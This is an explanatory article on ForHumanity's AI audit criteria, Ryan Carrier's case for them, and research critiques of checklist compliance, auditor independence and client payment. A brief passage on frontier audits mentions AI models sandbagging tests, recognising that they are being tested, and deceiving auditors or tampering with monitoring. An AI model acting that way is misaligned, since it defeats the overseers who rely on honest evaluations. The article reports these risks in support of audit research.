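# Assessments and criticisms of Ryan Carrier and ForHumanity's AI audits

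## How a ForHumanity audit works

ForHumanity is a nonprofit organisation that writes rules for auditing artificial intelligence systems but performs no audits itself. It trains and examines individual auditors, licenses the firms that employ them, and campaigns for governments to make audits of high-risk systems compulsory. It calls this arrangement Independent Audit of AI Systems. The rules are grouped into certification schemes, each of which sets requirements for one law or subject. ForHumanity's *Projects* page lists schemes for the EU's AI Act, data protection law in several jurisdictions, children's safety online, cybersecurity and hiring software, among others. An audited organisation either meets or fails each requirement, which ForHumanity calls a criterion.

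Ryan Carrier founded ForHumanity in 2016 after 25 years in finance, and he is its executive director and board chair. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, he worked in Standard & Poor's index business and at Macquarie Bank, then ran his own hedge fund, Nautical Capital, which used AI algorithms. In a podcast interview, Pondering AI's *Auditing AI with Ryan Carrier*, he said that he was winding up the fund in 2016, with two small sons at home, when he looked at where AI was heading and "got scared". He started the charity with no money and no plan. For most of its first four years he worked alone, reading and writing about topics ranging from unemployment to data ownership. ForHumanity began to grow into a community in March 2020, after he had settled on audits as its main work.

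Carrier models AI audits on the audit of company accounts. A listed company publishes its figures, an outside auditor checks them against public rules, and investors rely on the figures without checking them again. ForHumanity's *Infrastructure of Trust for AI* traces the system to 1973, when the American accounting industry set up a board to write common standards, which regulators later imposed on every listed company. Carrier wants the same for AI: public rules that the auditor did not write, trained auditors who are independent of the company, and a certificate that outsiders can rely on.

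Carrier gave his reasons in another podcast, MOSTLY AI's *How to effectively audit AI with Ryan Carrier*. He argued that most companies mean to follow the law until they get busy or distracted, and that knowing someone will check their work changes how they behave. Regulators usually step in only after someone has been harmed, while a compulsory audit, scaled to the system's risk, would happen beforehand. Carrier conceded that fraud also happens in financial auditing but said that the system works "99.999% of the time", which is better read as a figure of speech than as a measurement.

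ForHumanity acknowledges that the analogy with financial audits needs some adapting. Its AI audits test processes rather than numbers: who is responsible for the system, what risks they considered, what they decided and whether they carried it out.

### Audits and assessments

Carrier uses the word "audit" strictly. *Taxonomy* (Carrier and Brown, 2021) distinguishes audits from assessments and consulting, and the rest of the scheme depends on this distinction. (Shea Brown heads BABL AI, a company in the same field, and was then a ForHumanity Fellow, one of its senior volunteers.) An assessor or consultant works for the client company under a two-party contract and can give advice, teach the staff, suggest repairs and return to check them. The results stay private, and the assessor gives no assurance to outsiders.

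An auditor has a contract with the company but acts on behalf of a third party, usually the public. The auditor applies rules that somebody else wrote, gives a verdict without helping the company achieve it, and is legally liable if the verdict is false. Carrier and Brown cite Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after it approved Enron's books, as an example of what that liability can mean. They treat audit as the strictest form of assurance, a broader term for a statement of compliance that outsiders may rely on.

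The two jobs also differ in that an auditor checks matters of fact, while a consultant can help with matters of judgement. If a rule requires all employees to complete a training course, the auditor checks whether they all did. A consultant can help decide how to deliver it, such as in one room or online over a month.

Carrier and Brown concluded in 2021 that, by this standard, most services that examined AI systems were at best assessments or consulting, whatever their sellers called them. Reid Blackman recalls in *How Do We Audit AI?* that Carrier told him to stop calling his own work AI "audits", and that he came to accept the distinction. Miranda Bogen (2025) raises a similar concern about the field as a whole in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, where she argues that vague terms allow "checkbox compliance", which looks rigorous but misses real risks.

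Carrier distinguishes services by who is accountable to whom, not by how deeply they examine a system. A private assessor with full access to a company's code and data could learn more about a system than an auditor who keeps to the criteria.

### Who does what

ForHumanity's *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5* (2023) divides the work so that no party checks its own.

| Party | Part in the audit |
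|---|---|
| ForHumanity | Writes and updates the criteria, trains and examines auditors, licenses firms to use the criteria |
| Certification body | Performs the audit, decides whether to issue a certificate, bears liability for a false one |
| Pre-audit adviser | Helps an organisation prepare, in private and without guaranteeing a pass; may not then audit that client |
| Accreditation service | A government-approved body that checks whether certification bodies have the skill and finances for the job |
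| Government or regulator | Makes the law, approves or rejects the criteria, punishes breaches |
| Audited organisation | Defines what the audit covers, supplies the evidence, makes the required public disclosures |

ForHumanity would like the accreditation service and the regulator to play the roles described here, but it cannot compel either to do so. Carrier told MOSTLY AI that ForHumanity has "no authority" and wants none, since it only turns laws into checkable rules and then asks governments whether it has read the laws correctly.

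### Fixing the target

An audit under the manual begins with a contract between the organisation and the certification body. In the contract, the organisation defines the target of evaluation, meaning the system under audit and its boundaries. The target must contain an AI, algorithmic or autonomous component ("AAA" in ForHumanity's abbreviation), and it may include supporting systems that the component needs to work properly.

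In a worked example involving personal data, ForHumanity asks for a diagram of every data flow into and out of the system, the points where processing begins and ends, its purpose and legal basis, its physical location, and a list of what is inside and outside the boundary. If an employer wanted a certificate for software that ranks job applicants, the target might include the ranking model, the database of applications and the screen on which recruiters see the results. The employer could leave out a connected payroll system if it documented why. The definition must not mislead the public, but the organisation sets the boundary, and the certificate covers only what is inside it.

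Organisations often need more than one certificate. An organisation that seeks certification under the EU AI Act scheme must also hold a certificate for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, within the same 12 months. An outside supplier that provides the AI component may need its own certificate. ForHumanity now also treats one general scheme, described in its *CORE AAA System Governance*, as the prerequisite for all the others.

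The certification body then draws up a plan listing the people taking part, the law that applies, the documents it expects to see, the dates for any physical tests, and the sites or networks its auditors will need to access.

### Evidence

Every criterion comes with a stated method of evaluation. The certification body may replace the method with one that gives more assurance, never with one that gives less. ForHumanity recognises six kinds of evidence:

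1. Contracts that the parties have signed.
2. Correspondence from the past that shows compliance.
3. Internal logs, registers or databases, with proof that they are authentic.
4. Internal procedure manuals, detailed enough to show that the procedures are current and in use. High-level policies do not suffice.
5. Documents that the organisation has disclosed to the public.
6. Physical testing. The certification body may examine records of past events, watch something happen (a restoration from backup, for instance) or run a technical test, such as inspecting network traffic to see whether it is encrypted.

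The first five are all documents, and for the sixth the auditor may look at old records instead of running a test, so an audit can consist largely of reading.

The criteria mostly concern conduct inside the organisation. ForHumanity's *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement v1.0* (2026), which covers buying AI systems and uses the same format, has typical examples. One criterion requires top management to train the team of experts who advise on a purchase and to record the training in a log, which serves as the evidence. A more consequential one requires the ethics committee to assess whether a proposed system would use any of several forbidden techniques, including deceptive design that harms the people it affects. The evidence for that criterion is a procedure manual or correspondence.

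ForHumanity requires the organisation to document decisions of this sort. The organisation must show that it gathered the arguments on each side and presented the trade-offs fairly to the decision-makers. It must also keep minutes of the debate, state the risk that remains after the decision, and show that somebody acted on it. A plan to reduce a risk does not count unless the organisation carries it out. ForHumanity does not tell the organisation what to decide, beyond what the criteria require.

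### SHALL, SHOULD and MAY

A criterion's verb determines how binding it is. SHALL marks a requirement. ForHumanity uses it where a law or regulation imposes the duty, or where it considers the duty feasible and essential to protect people. Compliance requires sufficiently satisfying every SHALL criterion.

SHOULD marks a recommendation, and an organisation can pass a SHOULD criterion in two ways. It can do what the criterion recommends and document that it did, or it can decline, acknowledge that this leaves a risk, and document why it found the risk tolerable.

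In a criterion, the word MAY means that the organisation is free to choose and that ForHumanity considers neither option better in itself. To satisfy the criterion, the organisation only has to record which option it took, with the pros and cons. Its choice can still make other criteria apply.

The rule for SHOULD criteria matters most to anyone who reads a certificate. An organisation can comply with these criteria either by following the recommendation or by documenting why it decided not to, so two companies can hold the same certificate even though only one took the precaution. This is a defensible way to treat recommendations, and it makes companies that decline them record their reasons. How much the rule weakens a certificate depends on how many of the scheme's criteria are SHOULDs.

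### Committees, or one officer

The schemes require two standing committees. The Algorithmic Risk Committee deals with bias, privacy, security, model validation and threats to people's rights. The Ethics Committee must have members who understand human rights and the ethics of algorithms and who differ in background and outlook. Riskier systems may also need specialist committees, for example on children or people with disabilities.

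ForHumanity argues at length that committees keep their knowledge when members leave, make fraud and tunnel vision less likely, and give people colleagues to test their ideas with. It also admits that one strong personality can dominate a committee or turn it into an echo chamber.

An organisation can do without committees by giving all their duties to a single named officer, such as a chief risk officer, if the officer reports directly to the highest level of management. The certification body writes a Duty Designation Letter listing each criterion the officer takes on, and the board, the chief executive and the officer sign it. The certification report should note that this arrangement is riskier and less mature, and the organisation's disclosures must also document the risk. ForHumanity introduced the option because small and young organisations would struggle to staff several committees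 from the outset. The text sets no size limit, though, so a large company could apparently use the option too.

### The verdict and what follows

A ForHumanity Certified Auditor judges whether each criterion is met. To earn the title, a candidate takes a foundation course and at least one course on a particular scheme, scores 70% or more on the quizzes, and passes supervised closed-book exams. The auditor works for the certification body, which alone decides the result.

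ForHumanity calls its criteria "binary", which Carrier explained in AI Data & Analytics Network's *Interview with Ryan Carrier, The Executive Director and Founder of ForHumanity* as meaning that an outside auditor can say "with certainty" whether the organisation complied. The verdict is binary, but the judgement behind it is less so, because the auditor must decide whether the evidence is sufficient. ForHumanity supplies templates and lists of common failings to help with this, which can make auditors more consistent but cannot remove the need for judgement.

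According to ForHumanity's *Independent Audit of AI Systems*, an organisation cannot be partly certified, so failing one SHALL criterion blocks the certificate. At a closing meeting, the certification body presents its report and issues either the certificate or a non-compliance letter. If it refuses the certificate, the report lists the deficiencies. An organisation that thinks a criterion is wrong can appeal to ForHumanity's executive team. Carrier, the executive director, answers the appeal and may call on a small panel of Fellows. A successful appeal holds for one year unless ForHumanity extends it.

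A certificate lasts 12 months unless the relevant law sets another period. The organisation must monitor the system throughout and get a new certification if the system's purpose or context changes significantly. The certification body can issue a warning with a deadline for repairs or withdraw the certificate. ForHumanity lists the grounds for each, but a reported data breach, lapsed monitoring, missed performance thresholds and drift from the system's original purpose appear on both lists. The firm that issued the certificate therefore largely decides whether to warn or withdraw.

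### Changes since 2023

No later edition of the manual appears to be public, but ForHumanity's newer documents differ from it in places. The procurement guidance of July 2026 keeps SHALL and SHOULD but drops MAY. It describes a SHOULD as a recommendation "evaluated in context" and does not mention the written acceptance of risk. It adds employee handbooks and diagrams to the kinds of evidence, bringing the total to eight. Under physical testing, it lists interviews instead of records of past events and omits the warning that high-level policies do not suffice. ForHumanity wrote this document for buyers of AI systems, not auditors, so it does not replace the 2023 procedure, though it may show how the rules will change.

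ForHumanity's web page on the scheme still defines all three verbs almost exactly as the manual does. One difference is that, on the web page, an organisation that declines a recommendation "should" document its risk assessment, whereas in the manual it "must". Under ForHumanity's own definitions, this would turn a duty into a recommendation, but loose drafting is the more likely explanation.

Nearly all the published detail about these audits comes from ForHumanity and Carrier, who in these interviews was explaining his scheme in general terms, not answering a particular critic. Few published assessments name ForHumanity, and those that do mention it briefly. Researchers have written much more about audits with the same main features, such as reliance on documents and an outside auditor paid by the client. Most of the case for or against ForHumanity has to be built from that research, and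 each objection has to be checked against ForHumanity's own rules, which may already address it.

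## What passing the criteria shows about safety

A ForHumanity certificate means that an auditor found enough evidence that an organisation met the criteria. But the people affected by the system usually want to know whether it is likely to harm them. According to the checklist criticism of AI audits, an organisation can follow every required process and document each one honestly while its system continues to do harm.

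Bogen's warning about "checkbox compliance", like most versions of the criticism, is about AI auditing in general, not ForHumanity. How far it applies to ForHumanity depends on what the criteria require, what counts as evidence, and how much of the system the audit covers.

A ForHumanity audit can consist largely of reading documents. ForHumanity's *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems* (2023) gives examples of physical testing, such as reviewing how the organisation answered people's requests for their personal data, but these only show whether a procedure or safeguard works. None of them tests whether the AI makes accurate or fair decisions, although an individual scheme could require such a test.

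The manual makes it hard to pass with a policy that nobody follows. The organisation must show that it carried out its plans to reduce risks, and it must keep a record of the monitoring afterwards. The certification body's report must list the software and hardware versions that the auditors inspected. These rules offer less protection against a genuine process that ends in a bad decision.

The manual forbids a misleading audit boundary. But ForHumanity's *NYC Bias Audit*, which describes its scheme for hiring tools in New York, limits the auditor to the systems named in the contract and makes the organisation responsible for having all the necessary systems audited. An auditor can object to a misleading boundary but has no general power to investigate beyond it.

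### An invented hiring tool

In an invented example, an employer uses software to screen 400 job applicants, 200 from each of two groups. The software selects 60 people from group A (30%) and 42 from group B (21%). Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a US benchmark, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign of possible discrimination, though not proof. Selecting six more people from group B would have raised the ratio to 0.80. If the software treated the groups alike, chance would produce a gap this wide only about 4% of the time.

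Suppose the certification scheme contains these two criteria:

- The organisation SHALL measure the difference in selection rates between groups.
- The organisation SHOULD reduce the difference if the ratio is below 0.80.

The employer meets the criterion's "SHALL" requirement by calculating the ratio and logging the result, whether it is 0.70 or 0.95.

Under the SHOULD, the employer can change the tool, measure again and record the improvement. It can instead leave the tool alone, acknowledge the remaining risk and document why it finds that risk tolerable, perhaps because managers believe the scores predict job performance. ForHumanity's rules on decision-making would require the employer to present the case for group B fairly and keep minutes of the debate. If the employer met all the other criteria, the certification body could issue a certificate even though the tool would still select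 people from group B at 70% of the rate for group A.

ForHumanity's real criteria may be stricter. According to the manual, a process that uses protected characteristics, such as race or sex, or proxies for them "must go through bias remediation". An auditor could therefore refuse a certificate to an employer that did nothing about bias. But the manual sets no numerical limit on the bias that may remain. An employer that raised its ratio from 0.70 to 0.74 and documented why it stopped there might still pass.

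ForHumanity also has a scheme for hiring tools in the EU. Its *AEDT Certification Use Case Definitions* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk. (AEDT stands for automated employment decision tool.) ForHumanity's web page on the New York scheme describes the scope but does not list the criteria, so readers cannot tell from that page whether the scheme sets a limit.

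If the criterion read "the ratio SHALL be at least 0.80", the employer would fail regardless of its documentation. The problem therefore arises when the people who write the criteria let the organisation decide what result is acceptable, not from the pass-or-fail format. A binary criterion can limit a result as easily as it can require a record.

### Who sets the limit

ForHumanity makes two arguments for binary criteria. If every auditor applies the same rules and gives the same kind of verdict, outsiders can compare companies, as investors compare accounts. ForHumanity also wants rules that are "impervious to corporate dilution", and a company has less room to bargain over a yes-or-no requirement than over a score. Both arguments are reasonable, but they support binary verdicts in general, and neither is a reason for a criterion to require only documentation.

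ForHumanity leaves some limits open because it does not want to make law. Its criteria follow the laws and shared values of each jurisdiction, and it leaves contested questions to elected officials. ForHumanity says it supports gender equality but will write criteria without it for a country or region that does not hold that principle. A certificate therefore reflects the values of the place whose law the scheme follows, and the protections it covers may differ between jurisdictions.

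Where the law sets no limit, Carrier leaves the choice to the company. His example in the Pondering AI interview was drift, the gradual change in a model's behaviour after release. No law specifies how much drift is too much, he said, so setting the limit is an "instance of ethical choice" for the company's ethics committee. He believes every company has a right to its own moral framework within the law.

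Carrier also thinks the committee's job is to advise. He criticised the members of Axon's ethics board who resigned over the chief executive's idea of mounting Tasers, the company's stun guns, on drones. In his view, they should have explained the consequences and, if they could not accept the final decision, left quietly. Under this model, an auditor can confirm that the company heard the ethical objections, but the company may still overrule them.

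Letting organisations set their own thresholds is practical, because a credit-scoring model and a translation app need different limits. But it also gives them a reason to set loose ones, since a certification body can withdraw a certificate when an organisation misses its "agreed and documented thresholds".

Carrier proposes to address the remaining risk through disclosure. He compared this to American drug advertisements, which must list side effects, and suggested showing people a warning just before they use an AI system. He said auditors could physically test for such a warning. That test would show whether the warning appears, but not whether anyone heeds it. Disclosure also helps some people more than others. An employer could use a published impact ratio to choose between hiring tools, but a job applicant usually has to accept the employer's choice.

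### What auditors checked in practice

BABL AI, Shea Brown's company, audits hiring tools under New York City's hiring law, and its published audits show what this kind of work involves. Its lead auditors hold ForHumanity's qualification for the New York scheme but apply BABL AI's own criteria. The audits are therefore evidence about a method closely related to ForHumanity's, not about ForHumanity certificates.

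BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) covers pymetrics, a platform that assesses job candidates through games. Pymetrics ran the bias tests itself. The auditors inspected documents and data samples, interviewed staff and watched parts of the analysis. The results covered about 448,000 applicants and left out another 200,000 whose sex and race were unknown. The lowest impact ratio for any group large enough to count was 0.871, which is above 0.80.

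That goes well beyond paperwork, because someone measured the outcome and an outsider checked the work. But the criterion behind it resembles the invented one. If a ratio falls below 0.80, the company must show "justification for why the disfavored group is disadvantaged", but the criterion does not require it to close the gap.

pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment* reproduces a July 2025 audit of the same product. The platform sorts candidates into three tiers, and employers can change the cut-offs between them. The published test used only the default cut-off, the 50th percentile, so an employer that interviewed only the top tier might see quite different ratios. The auditors wrote that they "did not certify that the model is 'bias-free'", but the company's introduction to the audit describes its tools as "fair and unbiased".

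A system can also pass on weaker evidence. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results of the HackerRank's Plagiarism Detection System* (2024) concerns software that flags suspected cheating in coding tests. HackerRank had no self-reported data on race or sex, so it inferred both from candidates' names. In May 2023, more than 14 months before the auditors gave their opinion, it ran its tests on data from the preceding winter. The auditors warned that the data were limited in amount and quality but passed the system in every category.

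The version of that summary on HackerRank's help site also contains figures that cannot all be right. It lists 807 Black men and 807 Black women, with identical selection rates, but only 1,070 Black applicants in total. This may be an error in copying the report to the web, but anyone relying on the published figures would need to notice the discrepancy, which the overall verdict does not reflect.

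### Checking the company's tests or running new ones

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam et al., 2024) defends the method behind these audits in detail. It calls the method a "criterion audit": an independent outsider decides whether a system meets criteria derived from a law or standard. The criteria must be public, the auditors need standardised training and accreditation, and at least some results must be published. The paper cites ForHumanity's manual as an earlier attempt to borrow from financial auditing, and its own design closely resembles the manual's.

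In direct assessment, auditors test the system themselves or interview the people it affects. In indirect verification, the company does the testing and submits evidence, and the auditors judge whether the testing was good enough. For example, they can check the evidence against official communication logs or watch the company repeat a calculation.

Lam and colleagues acknowledge that direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping, where an auditor approves whatever the client submits. Indirect verification is more efficient when a company has many systems and a competent internal audit team. They chose indirect verification for their New York criteria. ForHumanity's manual permits both but favours indirect verification, since the organisation supplies nearly all the evidence and the certification body chooses the form of any physical test.

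Process checks can catch harms that a narrow test would miss. Lam and colleagues imagine a hiring tool that shows recruiters a ranked list of candidates over several pages. Candidates on the first page are much more likely to get an interview. If the company's risk assessment identifies this effect, the auditor can ask whether the bias test accounts for it. An auditor who received only a table of selection rates might never learn that the page layout mattered. The ability to catch such harms is probably the best argument for ForHumanity's emphasis on committees, risk records and procedures.

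The authors found several limits when they used the method. The audit depends on the law or standard behind it. Requirements that are too broad give the audit little force, and ones that are too narrow can turn it into a "checklisting exercise". Auditors must also judge whether evidence is sufficient, which is difficult and learned largely on the job. Companies could study the criteria to game them, although the authors did not consider this an immediate concern.

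Lam and colleagues also worry about uninformative verdicts, since a simple pass or fail can be hard for readers to interpret. Financial auditors have four types of opinion, each with a defined meaning, while AI auditing has no widely accepted equivalent. Lam and colleagues direct this criticism at the field, but it is also relevant to ForHumanity's binary verdict. ForHumanity has a partial answer, because its certification reports may distinguish "sufficient" from "mature" compliance if the audit contract provides for it. That distinction could give readers more information than the certificate alone.

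All the authors worked for BABL AI, which sells these audits, so there is reason for caution about the benefits they describe. Their account of the limits is more persuasive because they know the method first-hand and have a commercial interest in it.

### Governance, models and applications

Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Large Language Models*, offer a useful way to locate ForHumanity's audits. They separate three kinds of audit:

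- A governance audit examines the organisation that builds the technology, including its procedures and lines of responsibility.
- A model audit examines what a model can and cannot do before its release.
- An application audit examines a product built on the model, in its actual use and over time.

The distinction between governance, model and application audits was drawn for language models, but it also works for the hypothetical hiring tool. A governance auditor would ask who reviewed the 0.70 ratio and what they decided. A model auditor would run the ranking model on test applications. An application auditor would track who gets interviews at this employer from month to month.

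ForHumanity's audits combine parts of governance, model and application audits. The certificate applies to a particular system in a particular use, as in an application audit, but most of the evidence concerns governance. The manual's general rules require little that would count as a model audit. A ForHumanity audit is therefore roughly a governance audit carried out separately for each application. Mökander and colleagues argue that all three kinds of audit are needed together, and on that view good governance does not remove the need to examine how the model behaves.

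### How much access an auditor needs

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for how much confidence an audit can justify. The scale was written for companies that develop the most capable AI systems, not as a criticism of ForHumanity. It has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each requiring deeper access than the one before.

| Level | Access the auditors need | What they could still miss |
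|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Ability to query several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to the models' inner workings; samples of training and testing logs; decision and incident records; interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment |
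| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models and training data; authority to examine any system or decision over several years | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 immediately achievable. They expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year and considered AAL-4 infeasible at the time. They warned that audits at the two lower levels can find mistakes but are less likely to uncover fraud.

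ForHumanity's method does not fit neatly into any row. Its auditors read the kind of minutes and decision records that Brundage and colleagues expect at AAL-2, but the manual's general rules do not require them to run the model, which is the starting point for AAL-1. A ForHumanity audit could provide good evidence that an ethics committee reviewed a risk, but very little evidence that a system rarely gives dangerous advice, unless the scheme required a suitable test.

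Cost explains some of the difference. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, which few users of ordinary business software could justify. But directly testing a simple system can cost much less. An auditor with the 400 application records from the invented example could recalculate the impact ratio in minutes.

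Carrier also disagrees with Brundage and colleagues about how much freedom auditors should have. He wants auditors to apply rules that somebody else wrote, so that verdicts are predictable and comparable. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and widen their inquiry when problems emerge. Fixed rules make it harder for an auditor to favour a client, but discretion makes it easier to find dangers that the rule-writers did not foresee. Fixed rules with numerical limits could work well for a familiar problem such as unequal selection rates. They suit fast-changing systems less well, because people may not yet know what the important failures are.

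Testing has its own weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues want auditors at AAL-2 to look for "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance in tests. Testing is harder still because the models of 2026 often identify a situation as a possible test. Published test results can also be hard to interpret. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems from 0 to 2 on how fully they disclosed various details. The average was 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid.

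Carrier accepts that much AI testing is poor. Rumman Chowdhury, who works on public testing of AI systems, has said that weak methods create a "false hope of remedy". When the host of Pondering AI raised this comment with him, Carrier agreed and said that most organisations are not rigorous enough about data quality, whether their measures capture what they are meant to, or reducing bias. Chowdhury's comment was about AI evaluation in general, and Carrier did not discuss whether a certificate could create the same false hope.

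Elsewhere in the interview he argued that an audit should cover a system from design to retirement, because a company that waits until deployment has missed its chance to fix the source data. He gave the example of data scientists who remove unusual cases to make a model more accurate. Those cases are often people with disabilities or members of minorities. A test on similarly cleaned data would not reveal the problem, but an auditor who asked for the record of what the team removed, and why, might find it.

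## Who does the audit, who pays and what is published

An auditor who finds a problem in a client's records has to report it, even though the client pays for the audit. ForHumanity calls its auditors independent because they apply rules they did not write and may not sell the client anything except the audit. Many researchers use a stricter test and do not consider auditors fully independent if the client hires them.

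### Second-party or third-party

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) classifies AI audits by the auditor's relationship to the company. The company's own staff perform a first-party audit, a contractor performs a second-party audit, and an outsider with no contract performs a third-party audit. The paper's examples of third-party work include an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica found that the software wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants.

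By this definition, a ForHumanity audit is second-party because the certification body works under a contract with the organisation it audits. ForHumanity calls these audits third-party because the certification body acts on behalf of the public. Either usage is defensible, but a reader who associates "third-party audit" with ProPublica will overestimate how independent a ForHumanity auditor is from the client.

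The hiring-software company pymetrics paid for an earlier audit in which outside researchers examined its code and tested it on deliberately biased data. When the company marketed the result as a "third-party audit", other researchers objected in an open letter because pymetrics had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors.

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) use the terms more loosely in *Outsider Oversight*. They accept that a hired auditor may count as third-party, but class anyone with a contract as "internal" oversight. They also warn that a third-party audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from a company auditing itself. That can happen when the company chooses and pays the auditor, decides the scope and access, and faces few consequences afterwards.

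A ForHumanity client chooses and pays its auditor and defines the target of evaluation. But the client does not write the criteria or decide whether its evidence is good enough, and it can lose its certificate. ForHumanity's audits are therefore more independent than self-assessment, though still less independent than ProPublica's work.

### What auditors said in 2022

Costanza-Chock and colleagues also surveyed the field, cataloguing 438 people at 189 organisations, interviewing 10 leading practitioners and receiving 152 survey responses. Only 56 respondents had worked on an AI audit, and most respondents were American. The survey predates the recent state laws on advanced AI, so it mainly describes the field as it was while ForHumanity was developing its scheme.

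The authors name ForHumanity once in their findings, among the civil society groups that respondents consulted about best practice. The authors conclude that the field has no single source for it. The mention shows that some practitioners knew of ForHumanity and found it useful, but it is not an assessment of ForHumanity's audits.

Several results concern problems that ForHumanity is trying to solve. Only 7% of auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, only four linked to any results. And 80% of auditors had recommended changes that a system's owner did not make. ForHumanity offers a common set of criteria, and its certification bodies can refuse a certificate until the organisation meets the compulsory ones, which gives the auditor some leverage if the organisation wants the certificate.

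Carrier's main political aim is to make audits compulsory, and 95% of the respondents also wanted the law to require them, either for all AI systems or for high-stakes ones. But the means he has chosen, accrediting auditors and certifying systems, were among the three lowest-ranked of 13 possible regulatory measures, and 75 respondents put accreditation last. A low ranking does not necessarily mean opposition, since someone who thinks compulsory audits must come first might still want accredited auditors later.

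Costanza-Chock and colleagues nevertheless recommended a formal system for evaluating auditors, possibly including accreditation. A professional association, a public agency or an international standards body could run it. They feared that accreditation would become a "rubber stamp" and that it would shut out the journalists, independent researchers and community groups who have exposed many of the harms.

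ForHumanity's courses are open to people anywhere in the world. A journalist could take them and pass the examinations, but could issue a certificate only through a licensed firm and only for an organisation that had agreed to the audit.

### When the client pays

Research on other kinds of audit gives good reason to worry about who pays the auditor. Raji and colleagues describe a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when the government paid them from a common pool than when the firms they inspected paid them. Car owners who can choose their own inspectors tend to choose lenient ones. In an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, auditors were more lenient towards suppliers they had inspected before.

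Raji and colleagues propose that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay for the audit. They also want an oversight board that could discipline auditors, stop them from selling other services to their clients, and decide whether companies must change auditors periodically.

ForHumanity leaves the choice and the payment with the client but restricts the relationship in other ways:

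- A certification body may charge a reasonable audit fee and may sell the audit client no other service.
- A firm may not be both the auditor and the pre-audit adviser of the same organisation within 12 months.
- Certification bodies and pre-audit advisers may not regularly send each other an excessive number of clients.

ForHumanity's ban on auditors selling other services has the best evidence behind it. Raji and colleagues cite research in which financial auditors did poorer work for clients who seemed willing to buy other services from them later. In another study, emissions-testing stations with more to sell were more likely to pass cars that did not meet the standard. Raji and colleagues want an oversight board to consider such a ban, which ForHumanity already has.

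ForHumanity's other restrictions are looser. It does not say how many referrals are "excessive". The 12-month limit is also hard to reconcile with another passage in the manual, which bars an adviser from auditing its own client and mentions no time limit. If the 12-month rule applies, a firm could design a company's controls, wait a year and then audit them. In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026), who runs the assessment firm Schellman, gives a similar case as a reason to doubt an evaluator's objectivity. Desai was discussing a White House agreement with AI companies that calls for independent assessments without defining independence. ForHumanity does define it, though its definition has gaps.

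The manual has no rule on changing auditors, although ForHumanity's separate code of ethics gives further examples of what independence requires. The case for compulsory rotation is mixed, because an auditor who stays longer understands the client better. Annual renewal is a more serious problem. A certificate normally lasts 12 months, so a certification body must win the client's business again every year, and it may lose the next year's fee if it refuses a certificate.

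A similar dispute concerns the organisations that test the most advanced models. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations, has published independence rules for itself. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the rules overlook pending job offers and cannot stop a company from using future access as leverage. The yearly audit contract gives a ForHumanity client similar leverage.

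Ending client payment would not by itself make auditors independent. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many of the Forum's members have close ties to the AI industry through charitable donors and former employees. A central fund would also need rules about its donors.

Liability for a false verdict, however, gives a certification body a reason to refuse a weak case, because it could lose a lawsuit. Financial auditors can be liable to regulators and to outsiders who relied on their work. ForHumanity can write liability into its licences and standard contracts, but it cannot by itself give a rejected job applicant the right to sue a certification body. That right depends on the contract and on national law.

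### ForHumanity's own income

ForHumanity also has a financial interest in the system. It charges people for certification as auditors and collects licence fees from firms that use its criteria commercially, due when those firms receive revenue. It also inspects the firms' audit reports and working papers to check the quality of their work. Strict inspections could therefore reduce both the firms' business and ForHumanity's own income.

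ForHumanity's dependence on licence fees creates a conflict of interest, but this is not evidence that it has been lenient. ForHumanity reduces the risk by offering all licensees the same non-negotiable terms, so a large firm cannot bargain for easier treatment. It also wants a government-approved accreditation service to review its work regularly, which would be a stronger safeguard because the reviewer would not depend on licence fees. Until those reviews begin, ForHumanity could publish how many audits it inspects and what it finds.

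### The Enron argument

Carrier defends this system by pointing to financial auditing, where the client also pays the auditor. The obvious objection is that Arthur Andersen approved the books of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Carrier answered it in ForHumanity's *Auditing AI and Autonomous systems*, which also appeared in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. He was making a general case for audits, not replying to a named critic.

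Carrier called Enron "an outlier of the most extreme kind" and contrasted it with the "99.99% of regular audits". He blamed the failure on the loss of independence at Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen. In 2000 the firm earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so it was often checking arrangements it had helped to create. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 limited the consulting that auditors could sell to the companies they audited, and ForHumanity copied the principle into its licences. Carrier conceded that determined fraudsters will always beat a system with public rules and that "no system is foolproof".

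His diagnosis is reasonable but incomplete. ForHumanity's rules would have stopped the consulting work, but Andersen would still have had a $25 million audit fee to lose. Raji and colleagues note that many people blame the scandal partly on Andersen's fear of losing such a lucrative client, and a ban on consulting would not have removed that fear.

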